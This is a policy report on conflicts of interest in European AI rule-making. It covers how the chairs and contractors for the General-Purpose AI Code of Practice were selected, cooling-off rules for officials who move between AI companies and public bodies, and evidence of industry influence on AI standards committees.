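The call does not define an interest. It gives no examples, minimum value or look-back period. A current research grant from a developer would seem to count, at least as an indirect interest, but a grant to the applicant's department is less clear. A former employee who had kept shares in the company clearly had a financial interest. One who had sold them might have had nothing to declare, although the old job would appear on the CV. A paid advisory role would count as a financial interest, and an unpaid one might fall under "other interest".

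A declared tie did not automatically exclude an applicant. It mattered only if the AI Office judged that it could affect the person's independence. The call does not provide for an outside check, for example by an ethics committee, or explain how officials would verify what applicants told them. It also sets no limits on the jobs chairs could take afterwards.

The Commission published the chairs' names, but the call says only that their declarations and CVs "might be made publicly available". The Commission's main pages on the Code do not include the declarations, so a reader who wants to see one may have to request it formally.

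In the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the chairs wrote that the AI Office had selected them for their "expertise, experience, independence" and to ensure diversity. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) added "including absence of financial interests", and the third draft kept this wording. The addition is reassuring, but it is the chairs' own description of their selection, and it covers less than the call, which also ruled out other interests that could affect independence. Without the declarations, an outsider cannot tell from the drafts whether the chairs had no financial ties or only ties that the AI Office did not consider serious.

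About a week before work on the Code began, three members of the European Parliament questioned how the Commission was appointing the chairs (Bertuzzi, 2024, *EU lawmakers question commission's selection of chairs*).

The chairs were unpaid, so they depended on their regular employers for income. Most worked outside the EU, at universities such as Stanford, Oxford, Cambridge and Montréal, or at a think tank. Such institutions can receive money or free computing from AI developers, but the call does not state whether this support counted as an interest for their employees. It probably should in some cases, such as when a developer paid for the applicant's own laboratory, but a rule that covered every gift to a large university would leave very few candidates.

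Chairs who are independent of developers can still have other interests in what the code requires. The first draft included a measure on risk assessments by independent experts, and listed the growth of the "AI safety ecosystem" as a guiding principle. University laboratories and research groups could carry out such assessments, and would gain work and influence if companies had to commission them. There is no evidence that any chair stood to benefit, and the measure is easy to defend on its merits, but published declarations of interest would let readers judge for themselves.

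No chair is publicly known to have resigned or stood aside over an interest. The first draft named 13 chairs and vice-chairs, and the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) still credits 13 experts with the final text, which suggests that nobody left. It would be much harder to find out whether a chair had stayed out of work on a single clause, because the call contains no recusal procedure and the chairs signed a confidentiality declaration. They cannot reveal details of the drafting until July 2030 unless the AI Office agrees in writing.

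### What participants had to show

The AI Office did not require ordinary participants to be independent. They had to show a reason for taking part, and the evidence they needed depended on their group.

| Applicant | What it had to show | Link to the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | That it met the AI Act's definition of a provider | Existing or planned operations |
| Company that builds on such models, or industry association | A legitimate interest in the Code | Existing or planned operations |
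| Academic or independent expert | Relevant expertise, for example through publications | None |
| Civil society or rightsholders' organisation | A legitimate interest, and that it represented an affected group | An establishment or physical presence |

Organisations also had to be in the Transparency Register, the EU's public database of groups that lobby its institutions, so outsiders can start there when checking for conflicts of interest.

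The call did not ask participants to declare their interests. Academics took part as individuals and not on behalf of their universities, so a professor whose research depended on a developer's money could join as an academic without disclosing the funding. Even if the professor's comments were excellent, a chair weighing industry's views against those of academia would have wrongly counted them as academic.

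The tests were also easier for companies to meet than for campaign groups. An American developer could take part if it planned to operate in the EU, but an American civil rights group had to be present there already. The AI Office reasoned that the Code affects such groups only if they are present in the EU. The rule is consistent with the AI Act's purpose of regulating the EU market, but it excluded groups that might have studied the largest developers closely, since most of those developers are also American.

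As with the chairs' declarations, the call said only that participants' names "might" become public. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council, which represents authors, asked for a full list of individual participants but did not get one. She told Corporate Europe Observatory that she wrote down the names she saw on her screen during meetings and looked them up afterwards to find allies. Big companies had less need of such a list. Google and Microsoft, for example, used identical wording in lobby papers to argue that illegal discrimination should be an optional risk.

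### The provider workshops

The loudest complaints concerned workshops that the chairs held only for model providers. These were planned from the start. The call included dedicated provider workshops in every drafting round, in addition to providers' plenary seats, because providers were the Code's "main addressees". To be invited, companies had to assess for themselves whether they met the definition of a provider and supply evidence.

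By late March 2025 the AI Office had scheduled a fourth round of these workshops. According to Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, 15 American companies made up nearly half of the invited organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The French developer Mistral was also involved.

Everyone else met the chairs mainly in large online meetings. Participants submitted questions beforehand through a polling tool and voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered the top ten. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a group that defends freedom of expression, said there was no chat and people could respond to speakers only with emojis. A few participants got speaking slots, but they sometimes had to apply before seeing the document under discussion. The European Writers' Council complained to the responsible commissioner about a "rushed procedure".

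The Commission denied favouritism. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Kroet that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants could engage "through the same channels".

Regnier's second claim is hard to accept, because the AI Office's own call gave providers a channel that others did not have. A better defence would be that the unequal treatment was justified. Under the AI Act, the AI Office may invite providers to take part in drawing up a code, while civil society, academics and others "may support the process". Only providers have to carry out the Code's measures, and they know most about how their models work. The chairs were free to meet anyone else who asked. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain called the arrangement a possible compromise, since the AI Office had included civil society when the Act did not oblige it to.

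Google complained in January 2025 that model developers were "heavily outweighed" by others. They were outnumbered, but a few dozen companies in a workshop can have a real conversation with the chairs, which is impossible for a thousand people in a webinar. This matters most when a company tells the chairs that a test is technically impossible, because without an outside engineer in the room, the chairs have to decide on their own whether to believe it. Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* gives a reason for caution, noting that Google once claimed it could not handle requests under Europe's "right to be forgotten" and now removes hundreds of thousands of items a year.

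Workshop minutes could have reduced the problem. The AI Office promised transparency about the workshops, for example by sharing minutes with the whole plenary, and the European Commission's *Participate in the drawing-up of the first General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* repeated the promise. Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said that participants never received any. Some minutes seem to exist, because the Commission listed about five sets in February 2026 when it replied to a researcher's request for documents on the drafting. But participants who wanted to answer a developer's argument needed them in early 2025, before the chairs had finished writing.

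The chairs eventually offered something similar to others, announcing plans with the third draft for extra workshops with civil society and with companies that build on the models, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). Van der Geest said participants in the civil society workshop learned that only minor changes were still possible.

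The claim of unequal access is therefore well founded, and most of the proof comes from the Commission's own documents. Corporate Europe Observatory also argues that this access weakened the Code, which is a separate claim about what changed between the drafts and why.

### The contractors

The AI Office paid outside firms to support the unpaid chairs. It gave the work to the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. An earlier press report had said that Wavestone had no model providers among its clients, but Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl found commercial ties between all three contractors and such companies:

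- Wavestone announced in 2023 that Microsoft had selected it to help French companies adopt Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. It won a Microsoft partner award in late 2024, when it was already working for the AI Office.
- Accenture, which bought Intellera in April 2024, describes itself as a key partner of Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and NVIDIA.
- CEPS had Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft among its corporate members. Members pay between €15,000 and €30,000 a year and can contribute to its research priorities.

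Unlike the participants, the contractors were subject to a written rule on conflicts of interest. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that, under the tender, they "must not be subject to conflicting interests" that could harm their work on the contract. The Commission also asked bidders whether they had a conflict. It is unclear what the three contractors answered or whether anyone checked.

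How much this matters depends on what the contractors did. The call described their role as logistical and administrative, "such as consolidating inputs". Insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that the contractors prepared meetings, handled communications, collected questions, and reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. Summarising comments, unlike booking meetings, could give a consultancy some influence over a clause, because the first draft alone drew about 350 feedback forms and the 13 drafters, who had other jobs, would be tempted to rely on a summary. A campaign group's detailed objection to a testing clause could unintentionally be cut to half a line. The chairs could still read the originals, though, and the critics give no example of a summary that favoured a company.

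Wavestone, citing its customers' privacy, would not tell the two groups what it did for the AI Office, and it did not answer their questions about conflicts. Intellera, CEPS and the Commission had not replied by the time the report came out. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the two groups consulted, said the Commission has wide discretion in hiring consultants. He said such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest but could still compromise the contractors.

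In early June 2025 the two groups announced a complaint to the European Ombudsman. Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reported their allegation that the Commission had still not responded. They argued that the Commission should reject any consultancy with a vested commercial interest, and could point to a 2020 case in which the Ombudsman had warned about policy contracts for companies with a stake in the market concerned. It is unclear how the complaint ended. (The inquiry that the Ombudsman closed in November 2026 was about JTC 21 and did not settle it.)

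The AI Office thus applied its strictest safeguards to the chairs, whom it did not pay, rather than to its paid contractors. This is partly reasonable, since the chairs chose the code's wording. But a contractor's client list is easier to check than a professor's loyalties, and the Commission could have published the contractors' answers about conflicts without excluding anyone.

### The Signatory Taskforce

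The independent chairs' work ended with the final text of the Code. Companies now discuss how to apply it in a new body, the Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs and the independent chairs are not part of. Its members are companies that have signed the Code and chosen to join. The Commission has published the Taskforce's rules of procedure and list of members in a document called the Vademecum.

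*EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance* (Werner, 2026) describes how the taskforce works. Most signatories have joined. The AI Office calls a meeting at least once a year, and more often if needed, on its own initiative or at the members' request. Members exchange views on new research and on how to carry out the Code's commitments. They may also comment on draft guidance and gather views from third parties. The AI Office has promised to register the meetings and publish high-level summaries, subject to commercial confidentiality.

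The Taskforce cannot change the Code's wording, but it can influence how that wording is interpreted in practice. Suppose a commitment calls for "adequate" outside testing. If members explain to the AI Office why two weeks of access is adequate, and the Office then adopts that view in its guidance, the companies have gained much of what they could have gained by drafting the clause. The topics discussed are substantial enough for this influence to matter. At the fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the AI Office discussed how information about models' real-world use could feed into risk assessments, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.

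Declarations of interest would add little on the Taskforce, because every member is known to be a company with a stake in the outcome. The weakness is that campaign groups and independent testers are not members. They may contribute if asked, and they can respond to the AI Office's formal consultations, which the Taskforce does not replace, but by then the companies may already have commented on the guidance. A regulator needs to talk to the companies it supervises, and a registered meeting with a published summary is better than private calls. How much better depends on how detailed the summaries are and how often companies invoke confidentiality.

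The Taskforce could matter more when the Commission reviews the Code, which it expects to do at least every two years. By then the companies will have spent a long time discussing the text with the AI Office, and any new independent chairs would have to catch up.

### The code on marking AI-generated content

The Commission planned to follow essentially the same procedure for a second code, on marking and labelling AI-generated content such as deepfakes. As before, it used chairs and working groups, and the chairs and vice-chairs presented their first thoughts to participants and invited written submissions before drafting.

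The second process was more open in at least one respect. The European Commission published the minutes of the first working group meetings and a list of participants with *First working groups convened to advance Code of Practice*, so a group like the European Writers' Council would no longer have to copy names from a screen. The minutes let outsiders see which arguments came up before the chairs had written a draft, though they are not the same as minutes of a private workshop with companies.

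It is less certain that the Commission applied the same independence test to the new chairs or published their declarations of interest. If it reused the first call's wording, applicants would again have to guess which grants and former jobs counted, and publishing the declarations would again be optional.

Companies that sell tools for watermarking or detecting AI-generated content can also sign the marking code, according to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which set a deadline of 27 July 2026 for the first list of signatories. Like a testing firm that would gain from compulsory tests, a watermarking company may want strict marking requirements, preferably ones that its own product already meets. Chairs who guarded only against pressure from developers could easily miss this commercial interest.

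## Cooling-off rules for moves between AI companies and public bodies

Cooling-off periods cover some job moves much better than others.

| Move | Main risk | Fixed periods |
|---|---|---|
| From a company into a public drafting role | Loyalty to the old employer, or shares in it | One year in the US, for matters that directly involve the old employer |
| From a public body to a company | Favouring a future employer while in office; using contacts and inside knowledge afterwards | Up to two years in the EU and Britain; one year, two years or life in the US |
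| From one employer to another while keeping a committee seat | The new employer gains a drafter or convenor whom nobody chose with that employer in mind | ISO, IEC, CEN and CENELEC attach conditions to nominations and terms of office, not to past or future employers |

### From a company into a public drafting role

The US rule on former employers is 5 CFR 2635.502, part of the ethics regulations for federal staff. Suppose a researcher leaves an AI developer to join CAISI, the US government centre that tests advanced models. For one year, the researcher should stay out of any matter in which the developer is a party if a reasonable person would question their impartiality. The agency can still authorise the work if the government's need for the researcher outweighs that concern.

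Testing the developer's unreleased model clearly involves specific parties, but writing general guidance on how all developers should test their models normally does not. The one-year rule therefore protects individual evaluations much better than the drafting of standards. The regulation encourages, but does not require, an employee who sees another reason for doubt to ask an ethics official.

Financial ties can disqualify a researcher for longer than a previous job alone. Section 208, the criminal law on financial interests, has no time limit and can cover guidance aimed at a few companies, so shares may disqualify someone whose old job would not. A separate regulation bars a researcher for two years from matters involving a former employer that made them a special payment of more than $10,000 after learning of the government job.

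Paul Christiano's case shows how much the effect of the rule depends on which ties it counts. In April 2024, the US Commerce Department announced that he would be head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor. He had run a research team at OpenAI but left in 2021, well outside the one-year period. His link to Anthropic was more recent, because until that April he was a trustee of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's board. The regulation counts service as a trustee, so it covered the trust for another year, though lawyers could dispute whether it also covered Anthropic. Agencies do not routinely publish the recusals of staff at this level, so outsiders cannot easily check how the institute handled the question.

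The European Commission relies on disclosure and case-by-case decisions for people arriving from companies. According to its summary *Staff and ethics*, staff must declare at once any interest in a business that could compromise their independence. Officials can also take unpaid personal leave to work elsewhere. The *Commission Decision of 29.6.2018 on outside activities and assignments* (2018) bars them from taking a job during this leave that involves lobbying the Commission if it could create a conflict of interest, and requires them to declare their interests when they return.

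Seconded national experts are a different case because they keep their old employer. National administrations lend most of them to the European Commission, and some come from non-profit bodies. The *Commission Decision laying down rules* for these experts aims to ensure that they work "solely in the interests of the Commission". Experts acting alone need written authority to exercise the Commission's powers. This makes it hard for them to approve anything alone, but they can still influence a colleague's view of a draft standard.

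Britain also recruits from companies whose AI models it tests. Geoffrey Irving joined what is now the AI Security Institute from Google DeepMind, and the government named him as one of the institute's research directors in early 2024. British civil servants must declare relevant interests, and their departments decide how to handle them, but the rules on business appointments cover only people leaving government.

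### From a public body to a company

An official who hopes to work for a developer may treat it leniently before resigning. After the move, the official can call former colleagues or explain how the regulator makes decisions. A cooling-off period deals mainly with conduct after the move, though it may also discourage the company from offering the job as a reward.

In the EU, Article 16 of the Staff Regulations requires former staff to notify the Commission of any new professional activity, paid or unpaid, that they take up within two years of leaving. For example, an AI Office official who has helped assess a developer's safety reports and wants to work for that developer must send in a form at least 30 working days before the job starts. The Commission can forbid the job or attach conditions if the job relates to the official's last three years of work and could conflict with the Commission's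 legitimate interests. If the Commission does not reply within 30 working days, the official may take the job.

Possible conditions include a ban on working on particular files or on professional contact with former colleagues. The Commission must in principle also ban senior officials from lobbying their old institution for 12 months on matters they were responsible for in their last three years. "Senior" means directors and directors-general, so a technical specialist who knows a draft in detail is not automatically banned from lobbying. The two-year duty to notify also covers temporary and contract staff. All these officials and staff must keep confidential information secret indefinitely.

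In 2019, the European Commission refused 0.62 per cent of its officials' requests to take new jobs, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *From Facebook friends to lobby consultants* (2020). The report also describes an official who moved to Facebook with only a six-month ban on contacts. The low refusal rate is weaker evidence that the Commission is lax than it looks, because staff must notify it even of jobs unrelated to their old work, and it can approve a risky job with conditions.

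The European Ombudsman examined one such approval, for a staff member who had worked on competition cases. The Commission gave this person a list of forbidden cases and updated it after they left, and the Ombudsman found no maladministration. This method would be harder to use for AI standards, because a competition case has a name and identifiable parties, while someone who worked on "appropriate" testing could affect a dozen documents. The Commission would have to list the relevant standards and subjects as well as the companies.

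Colleagues in a working group would also struggle to enforce the conditions, because the Commission requires former staff to declare publicly that it has imposed restrictions but does not require them to say what the restrictions are (Euronews, 2024).

American law restricts what former officials may do for a new employer, and leaves them free to take the job. Under Section 207 of Title 18, it is a crime to contact the government on someone else's behalf, with the aim of influencing it, in these circumstances:

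- **For life:** on a matter involving specific parties in which the person took part "personally and substantially" as an official.
- **For two years:** on a matter involving specific parties that was pending under the person's official responsibility in their last year of service.
- **For one year:** on any matter, if the person was a senior employee and is seeking official action from their former agency. Pay largely determines who counts as senior.

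Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, left in February 2025 and later joined Anthropic to lead its work on socially beneficial uses of AI. In August 2024, the institute had signed an agreement with Anthropic for early access to the company's models. If Kelly took part personally and substantially in that agreement, Section 207 permanently bars her from representing Anthropic to the government about it. The law did not stop her from taking the job, and it allows her to advise colleagues behind the scenes, subject to her duty of confidentiality.

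Section 207 leaves a large gap for people who write guidance. Its lifetime and two-year bans apply only to matters involving specific parties, and general guidance has none. An ordinary NIST scientist could draft advice on testing, join a developer and ask NIST the next month to weaken the same text. A senior employee would have to wait a year, but even during that year an exception allows communications made solely to provide scientific or technological information, if the agency has approved procedures for them. The exception makes sense for a researcher reporting a flaw in a test, but lobbying over AI standards often consists of technical arguments.

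The AI Security Institute is part of a British government department, so the civil service's Business Appointment Rules apply to its staff. Senior civil servants need approval for new outside jobs for two years after they leave. Junior staff normally need it for one year, and only in certain circumstances, for example if they had official dealings with the new employer or saw its competitors' commercial secrets. Many people who test unreleased models will meet that last condition. The government can set a waiting period or ban lobbying, but breaking these rules is not a crime.

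### Changing employers while keeping a committee seat

If the convenor of an SC 42 working group leaves a university for an AI developer halfway through a three-year term, the move does not end the appointment. The ISO code would plausibly require the convenor to disclose the new job, but ISO does not specify who should then reconsider the appointment. The national body that confirmed the convenor could withdraw its support if it learned of the move and objected.

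If a developer hires an academic who is already serving as convenor, it will have a convenor on its payroll without having put anyone forward in the open call for candidates. This need not be improper, and replacing a convenor in the middle of a draft can delay the work by months. But the national bodies that accepted an academic might not have accepted the developer's employee.

On a Danish committee, however, whoever pays for an ordinary seat controls it, so an engineer who changes jobs may be replaced by someone from the old employer. Danish Standards would then have to decide whether the engineer should stay in the European working group.

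Outsiders may not notice these changes of employer. For example, it is unclear who currently employs SC 42's chair. A public record of each change would address the problem more directly than a waiting period, because often nobody has reviewed the appointment since the person moved.

The AI Office's call set no cooling-off period for the independent chairs of the EU's Code of Practice, so a chair could have joined one of the Code's signatories the day after publication. Their duty of confidentiality would have restricted what they told the new employer about the drafting, but they could still have used what they had learned about interpreting the Code.

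### The EU's Special Envoy for Industrial AI

A cooling-off period also does not cover someone who holds the company post and the public one at the same time. On 3 June 2026 the Commission appointed Jim Hagemann Snabe, who chairs the supervisory board of the engineering company Siemens, as its Special Envoy for Industrial AI. As an adviser, Snabe will write a report with recommendations, but he does not draft standards or decide which ones get legal effect.

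Jim Hagemann Snabe is an unpaid special adviser until 31 March 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission appoints Jim Hagemann Snabe as Special Envoy for Industrial Artificial Intelligence*. Special advisers work about 25 days a year on average, and each must sign a declaration that the role does not conflict with their other activities (European Commission, 2026). The 2018 decision on leaving the service does not cover special advisers, so its two-year notification procedure does not apply to Snabe. Agence Europe's *European Commission says it has put "robust safeguards" in place* (2026) reports that the Commission has arranged specific safeguards for the period after he leaves.

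The Commission said it had thoroughly assessed Snabe's outside activities before appointing him special envoy. He agreed to suspend his seats on Google Cloud's advisory board and the board of the AI company C3.ai while in the role, but kept the Siemens chairmanship. In *The EU does not view the activities of the newly appointed special envoy as a problem*, Cuomo (2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson who promised "very solid, robust, and targeted safeguards" but would not describe them, citing data protection.

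Four campaign groups asked the European Commission to revoke Snabe's appointment as AI envoy. In *Revoke the appointment of the AI Envoy* (The Good Lobby, 2026), they quoted the rule that a commissioner who appoints an adviser must ensure there is no conflict between the adviser's duties and outside activities. *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment* (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026) lists their other concerns, including Snabe's board seats at Bloom Energy, which supplies on-site power for data centres, and at the investment fund Temasek. One of the campaigners also alleges that he owns AI company shares worth millions of euros. *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict of interest questions* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that forty-one centre-left members of the European Parliament also raised concerns.

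The Commission's main defence is that Snabe will work only on innovation, not on legislation or regulation. Its own announcement appears to contradict this, because it gives him a role in policy on "coherence between technological innovation and the EU's legislative framework". His brief also covers data centres, which are Bloom Energy's customers. These published facts give the campaigners good grounds for asking questions. Whether the Commission broke its rules depends partly on safeguards that it has not disclosed.

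MLex's *Unanswered query over EU industrial AI envoy's impartiality draws in ombudsman* (2026) reports that on 10 September the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to remedy its failure to answer the groups' letter. *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations* (2026), which the Ombudsman published on 12 November, concerns the appointment itself and the alleged conflict of interest. This inquiry does not establish that Snabe or the Commission did anything wrong.

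### What long bans would cost

Limits on the jobs staff can take after leaving a public body interfere with their right to work. The European Ombudsman accepts such limits only if they are necessary and proportionate, and wants closer scrutiny of senior officials' moves because these carry more risk. She also notes that the Commission now relies more on contract staff, who have to find another job when their contracts end.

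A long ban would be especially hard on AI specialists, because two years away from advanced models is enough for much of a researcher's practical knowledge to go out of date. Candidates will consider that before accepting a government salary. A long ban on arrivals from companies would also hurt recruitment. If Britain had required a two-year gap between working for a developer and joining its institute, it could not have hired Irving directly from Google DeepMind and would have had to find someone else with inside knowledge of such models.

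How much a cooling-off rule burdens researchers depends heavily on what it forbids. Someone barred from contacting former colleagues for a year can still take the job and do almost all of it, but a two-year ban on working for any developer may force a researcher to leave the field. Recusal after joining government is also less burdensome than a waiting period beforehand, because a recused researcher draws a salary and can work on other companies' models.

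Even narrow recusals can hurt a small institute. If Collin Burns, the Commerce Department's first choice to run CAISI in April 2026, had taken the post within a year of leaving Anthropic, a leading developer, he might have needed authorisation to deal with tests of its models. The American rule allows such authorisations. An agency that published its reasons for each one could keep the expert while letting outsiders judge the decision. Extending the one-year rule to guidance aimed at only a few developers would close the gap for drafters without banning anyone from public service.

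## Evidence that company experts have changed AI requirements

Suppose a draft standard requires developers to have their models tested by outsiders, a developer's expert joins the working group, and the published standard only recommends such tests. Anyone who claims that the company weakened the clause has four things to show:

1. **Presence:** the company's expert took part in the drafting.
2. **Proposal:** the expert or the employer asked for something that served the employer's interest.
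3. **Change:** the text then moved in that direction.
4. **Causation:** the text would not have moved without the request.

Showing that a company expert caused a change is hardest, because the editor may have had another reason for it, or other people may have asked for it too. In AI standards work, there is plenty of evidence that company experts took part, a fair amount of testimony about what they proposed, and a handful of documented changes. Nobody seems to have proved that one of these experts caused a change to a specific requirement.

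### Who takes part

The three counts of JTC 21's experts used different methods. Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other websites for people who said they were involved in the committee or whom others named as members. JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness sent out a questionnaire in March 2025, and the European Commission summarised the results for the Ombudsman. *From trustworthy AI to technical standards* (Gornet, 2025), a doctoral thesis at the Institut Polytechnique de Paris, classified everyone registered in Working Group 4, which is drafting a broad standard on trustworthy AI.

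| Count | People covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate Europe Observatory | 143 found online | 54 from corporations, 24 from consultancies, 23 from academia and think tanks, 13 from civil society |
| JTC 21 questionnaire | The Commission gives no number | Civil society, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half |
| Gornet | 218 registered in one working group | Three-quarters from the private sector; almost a third from multinational companies |

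Corporate Europe Observatory counts 78 people from corporations and consultancies combined, or 55 per cent. Industry makes up less than half in the European Commission's summary. Yet in January 2025 the Commission had acknowledged that industry was still the majority, although it had no official figures at the time.

Consultants could explain the difference. Counting them as "independents", as the questionnaire may have done, lowers the industry share of Corporate Europe Observatory's list from 55 to 38 per cent. Reclassifying only seven of the 24 consultants would turn the industry majority into a minority, because the list has 65 people from outside corporations and consultancies. The Commission does not explain what "independents" means, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. Counting consultants as independent would also be a poor method, because a consultant whose client is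 an AI developer has much the same interest as the developer's own staff.

Uneven response rates could produce the same result. A committee of 200 experts might include 110 who work for companies or consultancies. If half of those 110 answered a questionnaire and 70 per cent of the other 90 did, industry would make up 55 per cent of the committee but only 47 per cent of the replies. Something like this may have happened, since a trade union representative chairs the task group and few industry representatives are active in it. The Commission does not give a response rate, so nobody outside the committee can check.

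Corporate Europe Observatory's sample has problems too. Some kinds of expert may be more likely than others to mention their membership online, though the group saw no reason to suspect this. Several of Gornet's interviewees explained that consultants use standards work to win customers, which gives them a reason to advertise it, whereas a civil servant gains little by doing so. Some companies, however, may discourage their staff from posting about it. The group's published breakdown also leaves 29 of the 143 people without a category.

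The committee's size is unclear. The Commission referred to more than 200 experts in all of JTC 21, but Gornet found 218 in a single working group, and Hennessy and Mügge report over 1,000. The 143 people could therefore be most of the committee or about a seventh of it.

Gornet's "private sector" figure of three-quarters covers everyone outside government and academia, including consumer groups, think tanks and staff of the standards bodies themselves, so it is weaker evidence of company dominance than it looks. Her figure for multinational companies, almost a third, is a better guide to the presence of large businesses.

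All these counts weight silent and active members equally. One of Gornet's interviewees estimated that only about fifteen people were active across all the working groups, and that many of the others read the emails and reported back to their employers. A company with three registered experts could therefore account for anywhere from none to about a fifth of the active members.

Positions of responsibility are more informative than registrations. Corporate Europe Observatory found listed editors for seven ISO/IEC standards. Six of the seven editors came from companies, including two from Microsoft and one from IBM. More than a third of the standards JTC 21 was developing closely resembled ISO/IEC texts, so some of these editors helped produce the texts that European drafts started from. Microsoft employees also regularly led at least three national delegations to JTC 21, although a head of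 delegation must present the national committee's agreed position.

The national AI committees that publish their membership also have industry majorities. Companies make up more than half of the French and British committees and 30 of the 52 members in the Netherlands. Civil society accounts for 4 per cent of the French committee and two of the 89 members of the British one. These figures come from membership lists, so they are more reliable than a LinkedIn search, but they cover only three countries.

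The number of laboratory experts who take part is unknown. Corporate Europe Observatory identified at least one current Google employee in JTC 21, along with four from Microsoft, four from IBM, four from Huawei and two from Amazon. It also found Meta on the British committee, but does not mention OpenAI or Anthropic. Google and Meta develop frontier models, but a Google employee who works on standards may never have trained or tested one. Gornet decided not to name companies. The laboratories may have had less reason to attend because JTC 21 is writing standards for high-risk uses such as recruitment software, while the Code of Practice covers general-purpose models.

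### What insiders describe

Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed more than ten people involved in European AI standards. One, speaking anonymously, had seen people from seven countries raise their hands at the same time and express very similar opinions. It looked like consensus until the expert realised that "they all have the same line manager". Another, Camille Dornier, had seen a company's expert defend a comment that a colleague had made on behalf of another country.

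Gornet and a co-author interviewed 16 JTC 21 experts between April and October 2024, including academics, consumer representatives, owners of small firms and employees of Big Tech companies. One academic described presenting a proposal and getting seven objections within ten seconds. The objectors came from seven countries but worked for the same company, under the same team leader. Two other interviewees reported similar behaviour.

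These could be two accounts of one meeting, possibly from one person, since both sets of interviews drew on the same small group of people. They could also be separate incidents, because the seven experts seem to support each other's opinions in one account and block a proposal in the other. Counting them as two independent pieces of evidence would be a mistake.

If the academic's account is accurate, it shows that the seven colleagues were present and coordinated their objection. If the objection stopped the proposal, the account may also be evidence of a change. But Gornet does not identify the company or the proposal, or say what happened to the proposal, so a reader cannot judge whether the objection served the company's interest. The colleagues may also have agreed because the objection was right. The academic conceded that it was impossible to prove that the company had planned it.

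Other interviewees described slower methods. They said experts from large companies argue that a standard is unnecessary, spend hours on one paragraph until others give up, or oppose numerical measures because the field is too immature. An expert who worked in both SC 42 and JTC 21 told Corporate Europe Observatory that lobbying by technology companies had often kept ISO/IEC provisions as recommendations, because "requirements cost industry a lot of money". This alleged change from "shall" to "should" is the one that matters most to a company facing a costly test, but the expert did not identify a clause where it happened.

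The most persuasive testimony may come from the head of a small AI company, who told Gornet that taking part was "self-serving" because a standard that used the company's own concepts would make it easier to sell a product built around them. People rarely invent statements that make them look bad, so this is good evidence that some experts make proposals to suit their business. Reformers usually want more small firms like this one on the committees. An industry expert openly described standards work as lobbying.

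That expert also defended the companies' role, saying that industry drives standardisation through its innovation and the resources it can commit. Some people outside industry partly agreed. One warned that precise but badly chosen requirements could destroy an industry, and others preferred standards that dealt with governance and left technical limits open. A vague clause therefore need not come from a company. Gornet attributes vague AI standards partly to standards bodies, which avoid difficult value judgements, such as how much unfairness is acceptable, and use general principles instead. These bodies also try to cover every use of AI with the same text, which makes exact limits hard to set.

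The Commission is another possible source of changes. Hennessy and Mügge found that its officials have been exceptionally involved in working group discussions, especially on fundamental rights. If a clause changes after a meeting that both a company expert and an official attended, the company may have played no part in the change.

Both sets of interviews have limits that their authors acknowledge. Ten of Gornet's 16 interviewees had joined through AFNOR, the French national body. She heard different versions of the same stories and suspected that people on all sides were using the interviews to promote their positions. Hennessy and Mügge relied on ten interviews, all off the record. Interviews can reveal how experts behave and what they think of each other, but they are a poor way to find out why a particular sentence changed.

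### Why the Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI work. Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, and some participants wanted JTC 21 to adopt 42001 to meet this requirement. The expert who worked in both SC 42 and JTC 21 described "a big push from the US, from Big Tech". Adoption would have served companies that already followed 42001, because they would have had little extra to do. A Microsoft employee had edited the standard in SC 42 and was also JTC 21's editor for the same item.

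The Commission found ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable because its management system has a different aim from the one in the AI Act, and because "risk" has a different meaning in each. According to the Commission, ISO uses the term for risk to the organisation applying the standard, while in the AI Act it means risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

A company that sells software for screening job applicants may face lawsuits and bad publicity if the software unfairly rejects disabled people. A manager who considers only risks to the company can weigh those risks against the revenue and decide the product is worth selling. The AI Act requires the company to start with the harm to the applicants, who lose out even if nobody sues.

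Sebastian Hallensleben, the chair of JTC 21, told Corporate Europe Observatory that ISO/IEC 42001 concerns an organisation and its processes, whereas the AI Act concerns products. One of Gornet's interviewees said that under 42001 an organisation sets its own performance requirements and then shows that it has met them. An auditor can confirm that the company reached its target without asking whether the target was high enough. The interviewee defended this approach, saying that fixed technical limits might soon be out of date.

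The Commission's finding does not prove that companies wrote a weak standard to suit themselves. ISO and IEC expect their standards to use a common definition of risk, and the structure of 42001 follows other management standards, including ISO 9001, the quality management standard. Much of what made 42001 unsuitable therefore came from ISO's usual approach rather than from anything specific to AI companies. SC 42 also finished 42001 before the EU adopted the AI Act, so the standard may serve its original purpose well even though it does not suit the Act.

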